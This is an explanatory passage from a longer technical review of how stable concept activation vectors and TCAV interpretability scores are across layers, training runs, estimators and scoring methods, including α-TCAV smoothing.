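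This effect can be large in Inception-v3, whose last convolutional block, Mixed_7c, is also separated from the pooling layer only by averaging. For the concept "necktie" and the class "non-blonde hair", all 30 support vector machine CAVs at the pooling layer scored 1. At Mixed_7c, the mean score was 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507, which is what 16 scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would give.

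Further down the ImageNet columns, agreement falls to 0.443 with the support vector machine and 0.244 with difference of means. A single CAV at the pooling layer scores either 0 or 1, so a layer that scored 0.5 for everything would have an agreement of about 0.5. An agreement of 0.443 is no better than that, and 0.244 suggests that the earlier layer mostly gives the opposite score. The ImageNet tests use only the concept "stripes", with animal classes that include zebra, lion, leopard and tiger. They support Nicolson and colleagues' finding that the third and fourth stages of ResNet-50 can disagree about stripes, but they provide little evidence about other concepts.

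Difference of means gives higher agreement in most cases, but the support vector machine does better at most ResNet-50 layers on ImageNet. Aslam and colleagues suspect that difference of means may give a worse concept vector on this more complex task.

They report that agreement is predominantly above 0.75 for the four layers before the penultimate one. Of the 48 combinations of layer, network and dataset in their published values for these layers, 38 exceed 0.75 with difference of means and 29 with the support vector machine. Some exceptions are close to the output. On faces with difference of means, the DenseNet-121 layer closest to the pooling layer has an agreement of only 0.200, while the layer before it has 0.999. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in the same block, so the activations of one layer may be only part of what the pooling layer receives.

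All of these comparisons are with the penultimate layer, so low agreement at both layer3.4 and layer3.5 does not mean that those two layers disagree with each other.

### Transformers

In the same study, the results for RoBERTa, a text model, depend even more on the classifier. Aslam and colleagues trained it to detect toxic comments and tested the concepts "insult", "obscene" and "neutral" at layers 7 to 11. With difference of means, agreement with the penultimate layer was 1.000 at all five layers. With the support vector machine, it ranged from 0.440 to 0.697, with no steady rise towards the output. The network and concepts were the same for both classifiers, so the support vector machine results are poor evidence that the layers encode the concepts differently. Perfect agreement is also easy to reach with three concepts and two classes if most scores are 0 or 1.

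Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, computed scores at every encoder layer of a vision transformer. They adapted the TCAV score to this architecture by computing a sensitivity for each image patch, weighting it by the attention that the network's summary element gives to that patch, and averaging over patches. They then counted the images with a positive average, as in the standard score. They trained 50 CAVs for each concept against random samples of the other concepts. The classes were "dalmatian", "dog sled", "fire engine" and "zebra".

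In most cases, the concept that Eggen and colleagues expected to matter most for a class dominated only in the deeper layers, so an analyst who tested an early layer could rank the concepts differently. The researchers think unstable CAVs probably cause much of the variation, which fits the RoBERTa results. The scores from deeper layers match human expectations, but they may not describe the network more accurately, because the researchers had no ground truth to check them against.

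Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, tested TCAV on 16 networks for which the correct answer was known. They trained each network to detect one of four skin-lesion features, using concept labels from another model. TCAV passed on a network if, in at least six of eight settings, the correct feature had the highest mean score and that score differed significantly from the random CAVs' scores. It passed on 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 networks and on none of the four vision transformers. The transformer result comes from only one network per feature, but it is a reason not to apply the ResNet-50 agreement rates to transformers.

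## How much does the vector change when training is repeated?

Aslam and colleagues found disagreement even between layers separated by only a linear step, so some of the disagreement must come from fitting the vectors. Redrawing only the random examples, while keeping the trained network, the layer and the concept examples fixed, isolates this effect. Each run then gives a slightly different CAV.

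CAV variability measures how much the vector differs between training runs. It is the sum of the variances of the vector's entries across runs, which equals the trace of the CAV's covariance matrix. It is also the average squared distance between one run's vector and the mean vector over all runs. Wenkmann and Garreau use it because it is zero only if every run gives the same vector.

The variability depends on the length of the vectors. Doubling every activation would double a difference-of-means vector and quadruple its variability without changing any angles. For vectors of length 1, the variability equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between vectors from two independent runs.

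### The 1/N law for difference of means

With the concept examples fixed, all the scatter in a difference of means comes from the mean of the random activations. The variance of a mean of N independent draws is the variance of a single draw divided by N. Summing over the units of the layer gives

CAV variability = tr(Σ_z) / N,

where Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the random activations and its trace, tr(Σ_z), is the sum of the units' variances. Wenkmann and Garreau derive this formula, which holds for every N and requires only independent draws with finite variances.

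In the earlier worked example, the four random pictures had activations of 0, 2, 0 and 2 in the first unit and 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the second. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so the trace is 1.25. If each run draws two of these four pictures with replacement, the CAV variability is 0.625. With 200 draws per run, it is 0.00625.

### From variance to angles

Let D be the distance between the mean of the concept examples and the mean of the whole random population. Each run's vector is the same displacement of length D plus an error with an average squared length of tr(Σ_z)/N. The errors of two runs are independent, so they cancel on average in the dot product of the two vectors, which leaves D². The average squared length of each vector is D² + tr(Σ_z)/N. The cosine similarity between two runs is therefore about

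D² / (D² + tr(Σ_z)/N).

Suppose, for illustration, that D = 5 and that a layer has d = 1,000 units that vary independently, each with standard deviation σ = 1 (isotropic noise). The trace of the noise covariance is then dσ² = 1,000.

| Random examples per run, N | Squared error, dσ²/N | Cosine between two runs | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.20 | 78° |
| 50 | 20 | 0.56 | 56° |
| 500 | 2 | 0.93 | 22° |
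| 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 7° |

The vector's direction can vary a lot between runs even when concept and random examples are easy to tell apart, as they are in this example. If the concept activations have the same bell-shaped spread as the random ones, an ideal classifier would misclassify fewer than 1% of examples. Two runs with 50 random examples each would still give vectors 56 degrees apart, because small errors across a thousand units add up.

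Once the angle is small, it shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many random examples.

In real layers, some units vary more than others, and many vary together. The formula still holds on average, but if most of the variance is in a few directions, the errors of two runs can happen to line up or oppose each other, so the cosine for a particular pair of runs can be far from the average.

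### The theorem for logistic regression

The weights of a trained classifier are not a simple average, so their variability is harder to derive. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights,

√N (β_N − β_∞) → Normal(0, V).

Here β_N is the CAV from N random examples, β_∞ is the vector it settles on, and V is a fixed covariance matrix. The error stays about the same size when multiplied by √N, so it shrinks as 1/√N. Its variance shrinks as 1/N under an added technical condition that rules out rare but enormous errors. The sensitivity of an input is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance also falls as 1/N, but the variance of the TCAV score need not fall at that rate because the score counts the signs of sensitivities.

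The theorem keeps the number of concept examples n fixed while N grows without limit. This matches common practice, since labelled concept examples are scarce and random ones are cheap. It rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Surrounded mean | In every direction from the mean concept activation, a certain share of the random activations lies further out |
| Intercept scaling | As random examples accumulate, the classifier's intercept falls at a rate that keeps the predicted probabilities of the random examples adding up to about n |
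| Consistency | The CAV converges to a fixed vector as N grows |
| Light tails | Extremely large random activations are very rare, as with bounded or Gaussian activations |

Wenkmann and Garreau's results depend heavily on the assumption of consistency, meaning that the vector converges. Under this assumption, they prove how fast it converges and what distribution the errors have.

They check the assumptions empirically and consider the surrounded mean a mild condition. They illustrate it with a two-dimensional projection of the income network's activations, in which random points lie on all sides of the concept mean. A point can be surrounded in the projection but not in the full layer. After a ReLU, for example, a unit that is off for every concept example has a concept mean of 0, and no random activation can be lower. This may not affect the proof, because its steps use only the other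 three assumptions.

The theorem also assumes a fixed number of units. Training with 300 random examples on a layer with 200,704 activations is far from the theorem's limit, so experiments are needed to check whether the 1/N trend holds in practice.

### Which vector the classifier settles on

Wenkmann and Garreau's limiting equations can be rearranged to give the vector itself:

β_∞ = (n/λ)(x̄ − z̃).

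Here λ is the penalty strength, x̄ is the mean concept activation, and z̃ is a weighted mean of the random activations, with weight exp(β_∞ · z) on each activation z. Logistic regression therefore converges to a difference of means in which the random examples that most resemble the concept get the most weight. With a strong penalty, the weights are nearly equal and the vector points in almost the same direction as the ordinary difference of means.

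If the random activations are Gaussian with mean m, the equation has an explicit solution, where I is the identity matrix:

β_∞ = (Σ_z + (λ/n) I)⁻¹ (x̄ − m).

The inverse matrix shrinks directions in which the random activations vary a lot, because these are less useful for telling the groups apart. With isotropic noise it shrinks all directions equally, so the two estimators agree. Otherwise they can converge to different directions.

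### What the experiments measured

Wenkmann and Garreau varied N, the number of random examples used to train each CAV, from 10 to 300. For each N, they trained 50 CAVs and computed the variability of the 50 vectors. They drew each CAV's random examples with replacement from a pool of 1,000 images or, for text, up to 50,000 items. They repeated the experiment ten times.

The image models included ResNet-50, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3 and a vision transformer, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". The concepts for the income network were "male" and "female". The text models were a sentiment classifier based on BERT and a small language model, SmolLM2, with sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts. The experiments also covered two models that combine images and text, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

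One study compared four estimators: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, difference of means, and concept activation regions, which replace the flat boundary with a curved one. It concluded that variability falls roughly as 1/N for every model and estimator.

They also fitted a curve, a/N + b, to the results, where b is a floor that more random examples do not remove. For ResNet-50, the fits differ widely between estimators. The values at N = 300 below come from the fitted curves.

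| Estimator | Second stage, fitted curve | Second stage, N = 300 | Third stage, fitted curve | Third stage, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.126 | 5.58/N + 0.064 | 0.083 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.498 | 2.12/N + 0.538 | 0.545 |
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.035 | 4.13/N + 0.000 | 0.014 |

Difference of means follows the law closely. Logistic regression becomes much less variable as N grows, but by N = 300 a floor of 0.100 accounts for most of its remaining variability. The support vector machine hardly follows the law. At the second stage, its fitted variability falls only from 0.79 at N = 10 to 0.50 at N = 300, and adding more random examples would barely lower it.

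The size of these numbers suggests that the vectors have length 1. If so, a variability of 0.50 means that two runs are about 60 degrees apart on average, even with 300 random examples each. The corresponding angle is about 29 degrees for logistic regression and 15 degrees for difference of means. Small fitted floors are less reliable, because the fit for difference of means has a floor of 0.011 at the second stage, even though the exact law has none.

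The optimiser is one likely cause of the support vector machine's floor. The standard TCAV code trains this classifier by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example, in random order. In his Cambridge master's dissertation, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Martin (2019) tested this method on synthetic two-dimensional data and found that it could produce surprisingly different CAVs from the same data when only the random seed changed. He attributes this to the default limits on training, which stop the optimiser early. Increasing N does not necessarily remove this variation. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the classifier's starting point hardly mattered, but that result comes only from the income network.

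Another possible cause is the imbalance between the groups. The support vector machine minimises the average loss over all n + N examples, so the concept examples' share of the loss shrinks as N grows. In the limit that Wenkmann and Garreau use for this classifier, the concept examples drop out of the loss. A classifier with a free intercept can then reach zero loss by setting all its weights to zero and assigning every input to the random group, and a zero vector has no direction. Analysts can avoid this by giving the concept examples more weight or by using groups of equal size. According to Martin, the original TCAV code equalises the groups by cutting all sets to the size of the smallest.

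On the income network, variability fell as N grew in every setting Wenkmann and Garreau tried, but it differed substantially between the three layers. In ResNet-50 too, the coefficient a is smaller at the third stage than at the second for all three estimators in the table. An N that gives a stable vector at one layer can therefore be too small at another, and Wenkmann and Garreau advise recalibrating N for each new architecture, layer or implementation.

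### Averages against trained classifiers

Difference of means is also faster to compute. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) measured an average speed-up of 46.4 times over a support vector machine, with a maximum of 63.6, using 60 concept images and 60 random ones for each CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau cite this result as a speed-up of about 46 times, but describe the comparison as one with logistic regression.

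FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the examples from the mean of the concept examples. The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, so the result points in the same direction as the difference of means, whatever the group sizes.

Computing the means is faster than repeated optimisation because it takes only one pass through the data. With 120 examples and the 100,352 activations of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, it takes about 12 million additions. The number of steps needed to train an exact support vector machine grows with the square of the number of examples, which gives about 1.4 billion here. Stochastic gradient descent is faster than that, but it passes through the 12 million numbers many times.

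The speed need not reduce quality much. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that their vectors perform about as well as those of the support vector machine and are more stable. They also show that the two methods agree under strong assumptions, including Gaussian groups with equal, isotropic spread. In Wenkmann and Garreau's timings on the income data, difference of means had the lowest variability for any given computing time. They recommend it to anyone who needs a stable vector, with as many random examples per run as the budget allows.

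Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, illustrate why a classifier can be less stable. They repeatedly drew two clusters of points in a plane, using different random seeds, with centres 5 units apart and a standard deviation of 1. The direction of a hard-margin support vector machine, which allows no training errors, changed from seed to seed. Their own method, the pattern-based CAV, which for two groups is the same as the difference of means, kept pointing in the right direction.

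A hard-margin classifier depends only on the points closest to the boundary, called support vectors, so one unusual point can change its direction. This effect should be weaker in a real layer. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that when activations far outnumber examples, a high share of the examples become support vectors, which brings the classifier closer to an average over all of them.

In Martin's tests on Inception-v3, 20 of the 34 striped training pictures were support vectors at one layer. Removing any of the other 14 left the support vector machine's CAV unchanged. With difference of means, removing any picture changed the CAV, but most of the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with the original.

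Martin also compared the spread of TCAV scores for stripes and zebras at a later layer, using ten random sets and ten training splits. The standard deviation was 0.284 for the support vector machine trained by stochastic gradient descent, 0.166 when he averaged 100 such classifiers, and 0.085 for difference of means. Averaging removes the optimiser's noise, so most of the spread left after averaging presumably came from the examples. These are spreads of scores, so they are only indirect evidence about the vectors.

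Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, measured stability by using the CAV to retrieve pictures. They trained CAVs for the concept "tail" on VGG16, an image classifier, with 50 random seeds, and counted how many cat pictures each one retrieved. The share ranged from 18% to 86%, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Their comparison examples were random numbers instead of photographs, so this spread may not apply to ordinary TCAV.

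Their modified method, which nudges the inputs so that the two groups move further from the boundary and combines ten classifiers, reduced the standard deviation to 6.4 points. Averaging ten independent estimates would by itself divide a standard deviation by about 3.2, reducing it from 21 points to 6.6. The averaging could therefore explain most of the gain, although the share of pictures found does not depend on the vector in such a simple way. In the abstract, they attribute the improvement to this averaging together with another step, which makes the random activations perpendicular to the concept activations, but in their results the variant with that step has a standard deviation of 12.88.

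### A stable vector can be the wrong one

Adding random examples brings the CAV closer to its limit but does not change the limit. An example based on the second toy experiment of Pahde and colleagues shows how the limit can differ from the concept's true direction. Suppose the concept raises the first unit of a two-unit layer by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the true direction is (1, 0). Each unit has independent noise with variance 0.5, and both share a noise source with variance 1 along the diagonal.

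The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.5), because subtracting half of the second unit cancels some of the shared noise and makes the concept easier to detect. However, this vector is 27 degrees from the concept direction, (1, 0), and adding more examples does not reduce the error. The difference of means converges to (1, 0).

Pahde and colleagues also tested this on trained networks. They inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so that they had each picture with and without the concept. They took the resulting change in the activations as the true direction. The difference-of-means vector was significantly closer to this direction than the support vector machine's vector at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on three datasets. The support vector machine was better at detecting the concept, so the better method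 depends on what the vector is used for.

Difference of means can also give the wrong direction if the concept examples are unrepresentative. Martin's striped examples were mostly pictures filled edge to edge with a striped texture. A support vector machine trained on them classified only 44 of 150 zebra photographs as striped. When he added one of the misclassified photographs to the concept set and retrained, the number rose to 136. Repeating the training with new random examples would not have revealed this problem.

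Repeated runs with fixed concept examples also leave out the chance involved in choosing those examples. If each run redraws both sets, the variability of the difference of means becomes

tr(Σ_x)/n + tr(Σ_z)/N,

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the concept activations. The first term does not depend on N, so only more concept examples can reduce it.

This term can be large. In the layer with 1,000 units, suppose the two population means are 5 apart, the concept activations also have a standard deviation of 1, and n = 50. With N = 500 and the same 50 concept examples in every run, the cosine between two runs is about 0.96. If each run also draws new concept examples, the cosine is about 0.53, and adding more random examples cannot raise it above 0.56. Reusing the concept examples makes the vector look more stable because their sampling error is the same in every run.

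At one layer of Inception-v3, Martin repeatedly removed 30 of the 34 concept pictures at random and retrained the CAV on the remaining four. The lowest cosine similarity with the original CAV was about 0.75 for "striped" and about 0.6 for "grassland". Martin suggests that the similarity was lower for "grassland" because its pictures are less alike. Their average distance from their own mean was 98.8, compared with 75.3 for the striped pictures and 107.5 for random ones. Each set of four was part of the original set, so CAVs trained on two separate draws of four pictures would probably be less similar to each other.

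## Why can the importance score stay unstable when the vector has settled?

With enough random examples per run, a CAV and the sensitivities computed from it barely change from one run to the next. The TCAV score can still vary because it counts how many sensitivities are positive. If a zebra picture's sensitivity changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the picture drops out of the count.

### Inputs at zero and inputs near zero

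Difference of means makes the mechanism easy to follow. Let ∇g be the gradient of one picture, x̄ the mean concept activation and z₁ to z_N the random activations. Before the CAV is scaled to length 1, the sensitivity is

S = average over j of ∇g · (x̄ − z_j).

The sensitivity is the mean of N numbers, one from each random example. In the earlier worked example, the four random pictures contribute 1.4, −0.6, 0.2 and −1.8 for picture C. The first run averaged the first two and got 0.4, while the second run averaged the other two and got −0.8, so the sensitivity for C changed sign.

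Suppose those four pictures are the whole random population. The contributions for C then average −0.2, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If each run draws two pictures with replacement, 6 of the 16 equally likely draws give C a positive sensitivity. C's sensitivity is positive in about 11% of runs with 50 draws each, and in fewer than one in 10,000 runs with 500. Its average sensitivity is close to zero, so its sign varies between runs unless each run uses enough random examples.

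A picture G with gradient (7, −8) has contributions of 11, −3, 3 and −11, which average exactly zero. More random examples bring the sensitivity of G closer to zero, but its sign is still about as likely to be positive as negative, however many examples each run uses.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, describe both cases with one model. For a fixed input, they treat the sensitivity over repeated runs as normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The probability of a positive sensitivity is then

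p = Φ(√N μ/σ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Counting a positive sensitivity as 1 and any other as 0 gives a variance of p(1 − p). This is at most 0.25, which is also the largest variance any quantity between 0 and 1 can have. The table gives the variance for three inputs.

| Random examples per run, N | μ/σ = 0 | μ/σ = 0.01 | μ/σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.182 |
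| 500 | 0.25 | 0.242 | 0.0125 |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.182 | below 0.0001 |
| 50,000 | 0.25 | 0.0125 | below 0.0001 |

An input ten times closer to zero needs 100 times as many random examples. Experiments with at most a few hundred per run can't distinguish the cases in the first two columns, even though the variance never falls in one and eventually vanishes in the other.

A single picture is unlikely to have a sensitivity of exactly zero, since its gradient would have to be perpendicular to the vector the CAV settles on. But a whole class can have zero sensitivity if the concept has no direction of its own. When each run trains a CAV on two new random sets, the difference between the sets averages to zero across runs. Larger sets make the difference of means shorter, but its direction stays just as random. The individual scores averaged into a null score therefore don't settle as the set size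 N grows, even though their mean does.

### From one input to a class

All the pictures in a run share one CAV, so the signs of their sensitivities tend to flip together between runs, and averaging over a large class does not remove the noise. If two pictures have a mean sensitivity of zero and their sensitivities have correlation r across runs, the covariance of their signs, counted as 0 or 1, is arcsin(r)/(2π), or 0.083 for r = 0.5. If a fifth of a large class consists of such pictures, with r = 0.5 for each pair, the variance of the class score is at least 0.2² × 0.083 = 0.0033, a standard deviation of about 0.06.

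The score does settle when a class's mean sensitivities are spread smoothly through zero. Only pictures in a narrow band around zero then have uncertain signs, and the width of that band shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The score's error shrinks at the same rate, so its variance eventually falls as 1/N. The variance can level off above zero only if a group of pictures has a mean sensitivity of exactly zero or the vector never settles.

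### The plateau

Wenkmann and Garreau found that in many settings the variance of the TCAV score falls at first and then levels off at medium to high N. They attribute this to "borderline points", which are inputs on or near the boundary where the sensitivity changes sign. They argue that the covariance between two such points stays constant as the CAV improves, so the variance of the score does too. This holds only for points exactly on the boundary, since the covariance eventually vanishes for points near it.

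They fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the variance of the scores for N from 10 to 300, as they did for the vectors. The standard deviations below come from those curves.

| Model and layer | Estimator | Fitted variance of the score | Standard deviation, N = 10 | Standard deviation, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, second stage | Logistic regression | 0.0396/N + 0.0013 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
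| ResNet-50, second stage | Support vector machine | 0.0168/N + 0.0031 | 0.069 | 0.056 |
| ResNet-50, second stage | Difference of means | 0.0429/N + 0.0003 | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| BERT, encoder layer 4 | Logistic regression | 0.329/N + 0.0226 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| BERT, encoder layer 4 | Difference of means | 0.449/N + 0.0000 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The plateau depends heavily on the estimator. At the BERT layer, the standard deviation with logistic regression is still 0.15 at N = 300, while the curve for difference of means has practically no floor. Borderline points alone don't easily explain this gap. Each estimator settles on its own vector and so has its own borderline points, but nothing suggests that difference of means should have fewer of them.

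At the second stage of ResNet-50, the three estimators rank in the same order by the floor in their score variability as by the floor in their CAV variability. Much of the plateau in these settings probably has a simpler explanation, which is that the vectors have not settled and counting signs passes their noise on to the score.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Since more random examples per run may not help, Wenkmann and Garreau tested whether more runs would. On the image task, they divided R = 2,000 random examples among s runs, and varied s. For each s, they computed the multi-run score ten times and took the variance of the ten results, then repeated the procedure ten times. The variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/s.

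They explain this with the standard rule that the average of s independent scores has 1/s of the variance of one score. This holds across run sizes only if the variance of a single run stays the same as the runs get smaller. Schnoor and colleagues object that it increases, because smaller runs have noisier CAVs.

The fitted curves allow a rough check. If one run of N examples has variance a/N + b, the average of s runs with R/s examples each has variance

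a/R + b/s.

Splitting the budget across more runs reduces only the variance floor, b. For logistic regression at the second stage of ResNet-50, going from 10 runs to 100 would cut the variance from 0.00015 to 0.00003. For difference of means at the BERT layer, b is practically zero, so the variance would stay at 0.0002 regardless of the split. Using many runs therefore helps most with trained classifiers whose scores have a high floor.

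Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs of modest size for anyone who needs stable TCAV scores, for instance to rank concepts. They note that this takes longer, since doubling s multiplied the running time by about 1.5 in their experiments.

### What splitting does to the average

A stable score can still be far from the score that a noise-free vector would give. In the Gaussian model, the average multi-run score for one input is Φ(√N μ/σ), where N is the number of random examples in each run. The formula does not include the number of runs. With a budget of R = 500, the two ways of using it compare as follows.

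| μ/σ | One run of 500: mean | One run of 500: variance | Ten runs of 50: mean | Ten runs of 50: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.868 | 0.114 | 0.638 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.0125 | 0.760 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | below 0.0001 | 0.921 | 0.007 |

For a neutral input, splitting cuts the variance by a factor of ten and leaves the mean at 0.5, the sensible answer. For an input with μ/σ = 0.1, the concept raises the logit, so the noise-free answer is 1. A single run almost always gives 1, while the average of ten runs has a mean of 0.760 and a slightly higher variance. The mean squared distance from 1 is 0.013 for one run and 0.076 for the average of ten.

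More runs of 50 don't correct this. A thousand of them would give 0.760 very precisely, and the t-test against 0.5 would be highly significant.

The effect also changes how to interpret a class score. Suppose every zebra picture has μ/σ = 0.1. Every picture is then sensitive to stripes in the right direction, so the noise-free TCAV score is 1. From a multi-run score of 0.76, however, a reader might conclude that stripes matter for only about three quarters of the pictures. Two analysts who use 50 and 500 random examples per run would report different scores for the same network, layer and concept, even though neither made a mistake.

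### Replacing the sign with a smooth function

Averaging the sensitivities themselves avoids the threshold. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses a magnitude TCAV score, which is the average sensitivity over the inputs that the network assigns to the class. In the worked example, the magnitude score is 0.42 for the first random set and 0.41 for the second, while the ordinary score falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

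The average sensitivity is the dot product of the average gradient and the CAV, so its variance falls as 1/N, like that of a single sensitivity. But it has no fixed range, it depends on the scale of the layer, and a few images with steep gradients can outweigh the rest. It also isn't always steadier, as the magnitude aggregate in the Captum example showed.

Schnoor and colleagues propose a compromise, α-TCAV, which replaces the sign of each sensitivity S with Φ(αS). This function is 0.5 at S = 0 and approaches 0 for large negative S and 1 for large positive S, with α setting its steepness. As α approaches zero, every input gets 0.5, and as α approaches infinity, the result approaches the ordinary TCAV score. The analyst trains one CAV on the whole budget R, so S has variance σ²/R.

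They single out two values of α. The first, α*, reproduces the mean of the multi-run score with s runs:

α* = √(R/(s − 1)) / σ.

The formula comes from working out what s smaller runs would give, without carrying them out. Given the sensitivity S of the whole-budget vector, the sensitivity in one of these runs would vary around S with variance (s − 1)σ²/R, so it would be positive with probability Φ(α*S). The α* score is therefore the average of the multi-run score over all the ways of dividing the same evidence. This averaging removes the randomness of the division, so the α* score's variance can't be larger than the multi-run score's.

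With the second value, α† = √R/σ, the score Φ(√R S/σ) is the probability that μ is positive, assuming every value of μ was equally plausible before S was observed. A score of 0.67 for one input means a two-in-three chance that a CAV computed from unlimited examples would have a positive effect on the logit. The score doesn't measure how large that effect is.

With σ = 1, R = 500 and s = 10, α* is 7.5 and α† is 22.4. A sensitivity of 0.02, less than half its standard deviation of 0.045, counts as 0.56 with α*, 0.67 with α† and 1 in the ordinary score. A sensitivity of 0.1 counts as 0.77, 0.99 and 1, respectively. The next table compares all four methods over repeated draws of the 500 examples.

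| Method | Variance at μ = 0 | Mean at μ/σ = 0.1 | Variance at μ/σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, sign | 0.25 | 0.987 | 0.0125 |
| Ten runs, signs averaged | 0.025 | 0.760 | 0.018 |
| One vector, α* | 0.016 | 0.760 | 0.010 |
| One vector, α† | 0.083 | 0.943 | 0.011 |

The α* score has the same mean as the multi-run score and about a third less variance for a neutral input. The α† score keeps more of a real effect but varies more when there is none. At μ = 0, it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

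Neither choice removes the plateau for an input exactly at zero. As the budget R grows, S shrinks as 1/√R while α grows as √R, so the spread of αS stays the same. The variances of 0.016 and 0.083 are the same for R = 500 and R = 5 million. With a fixed α they would shrink to zero as R grows, but the score would depend on the units of the sensitivity, and an analyst would have to justify the value of α at every layer.

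### Scaling each input separately

The value of σ differs between pictures in a class because a picture with a steep gradient has larger and noisier sensitivities. The spread of sensitivities across the class cannot replace σ because it mixes noise in the CAV with real differences between pictures.

Schnoor and colleagues therefore estimate the noise for each picture. They take the covariance matrix Σ of the CAV and compute

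τ² = ∇gᵀ Σ ∇g,

which is the variance of that picture's sensitivity over repeated CAVs. The class score is the average of Φ(κS/τ) over the pictures. Setting κ = 1 corresponds to α†, and κ = 1/√(s − 1) corresponds to α*. Rescaling the CAV changes S and τ by the same factor, so it has no effect on the score.

Difference of means does not require building the full matrix Σ, which would have about 10 billion entries for a layer with 100,352 activations. Instead, the analyst can take the dot product of the picture's gradient with each random example's activations, compute the variance of the results and divide it by the number of random examples. The concept examples add a similar term.

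The next table does this for the two runs of the worked example, with κ = 1, unscaled CAVs (4, 3) and (4, 4), and the concept examples treated as fixed.

| Picture | τ | S, first run | Φ(S/τ) | S, second run | Φ(S/τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 5.5 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.4 | 0.69 | −0.8 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.73 | −2.5 | 0.00 | −2.0 | 0.00 |
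| Class score | | | 0.67 | | 0.54 |

The smooth score changes by 0.13 between the runs, about half the 0.25 change in the ordinary score. Pictures A, B and D count almost exactly as before. The difference comes entirely from C, whose sensitivity is less than one standard deviation from zero in both runs.

A picture whose gradient is zero contributes 0.5, whereas the ordinary score counts it the same as a picture for which the concept lowers the logit.

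For the class as a whole, Schnoor and colleagues prove that the α* score has the same expected value as the multi-run score and no larger variance, so its mean squared error against any fixed target is no larger either. The proof allows for dependence between pictures that share a CAV, but it assumes normally distributed CAVs and the true Σ. The result may not hold exactly when Σ is estimated.

### The test on bird photographs

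Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs labeled by species and attributes. They kept an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 fixed, fitted a small non-linear classifier on top and repeated the experiment with three network seeds. Only the classifier changes between seeds, so the test does not measure how much the scores would differ between fully retrained networks.

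They computed scores for ten attributes and ten bird classes, with total budgets of 40, 160 and 400 examples. For each setting they drew the examples 250 times and computed difference-of-means CAVs. For the multi-run score, they split each budget equally across five runs, leaving only eight examples per run at the smallest budget.

The variance of the class score fell as the budget grew for every method. The ordinary score varied most throughout, and the α* score varied least while staying close to the multi-run score. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts, with rank correlations close to 1 between α* and the multi-run score and between α† and the ordinary score. Smoothing therefore makes little difference to an analyst who only wants to know which concepts rank highest overall. These rankings come from aggregated results, though, and the lower variance could still improve a ranking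 from a single draw.

In Schnoor and colleagues' results on bird classes, the variance of the ordinary score fell with more data. Yet they introduce α-TCAV with the claim that more data does not help a weak or neutral concept, because its sign remains random. The claim is true for inputs whose sensitivity to the concept is exactly zero, but the bird classes evidently contain few such inputs, or their effects are small.

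The variance of the class score generally fell more slowly than 1/N, although the variance of the CAV along the gradients followed 1/N closely. Schnoor and colleagues attribute this to the non-linear scoring and to the CAV that all inputs share. Inputs whose directional derivative is near zero would produce the same pattern. For an input with μ/σ = 0.05, going from 40 to 400 examples cuts the variance of the sign from 0.235 to 0.133, which is less than a twofold drop, whereas 1/N scaling would give a tenfold drop.

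The bird result and the plateau do not rule each other out. The bird experiment used difference of means, for which Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted score floors in ResNet-50 and BERT are close to zero. Their clearest plateaus for these models come from trained classifiers, which the bird experiment did not include. Comparing the two results directly would require both kinds of estimator on the same network and concepts.

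### Many runs or one vector

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many modest runs to get a stable score, while Schnoor and colleagues recommend using the whole budget for one vector, with a smooth score. Both reject scoring a single run by signs, but they disagree about how to compute the class score from the vector.

Averaging over runs requires few assumptions, since it works with any classifier and needs no estimate of Σ. It also averages out the optimiser's randomness, which matters for support vector machines trained by stochastic gradient descent. Training one such classifier on all the examples would leave that randomness in place, and the formula for Σ under difference of means does not include it. The runs must use separate random examples to be independent, and the reduction by 1/s requires the variance of a single run not to rise much as the runs get smaller. However, the score depends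 on the number of examples per run and moves towards 0.5 as that number falls.

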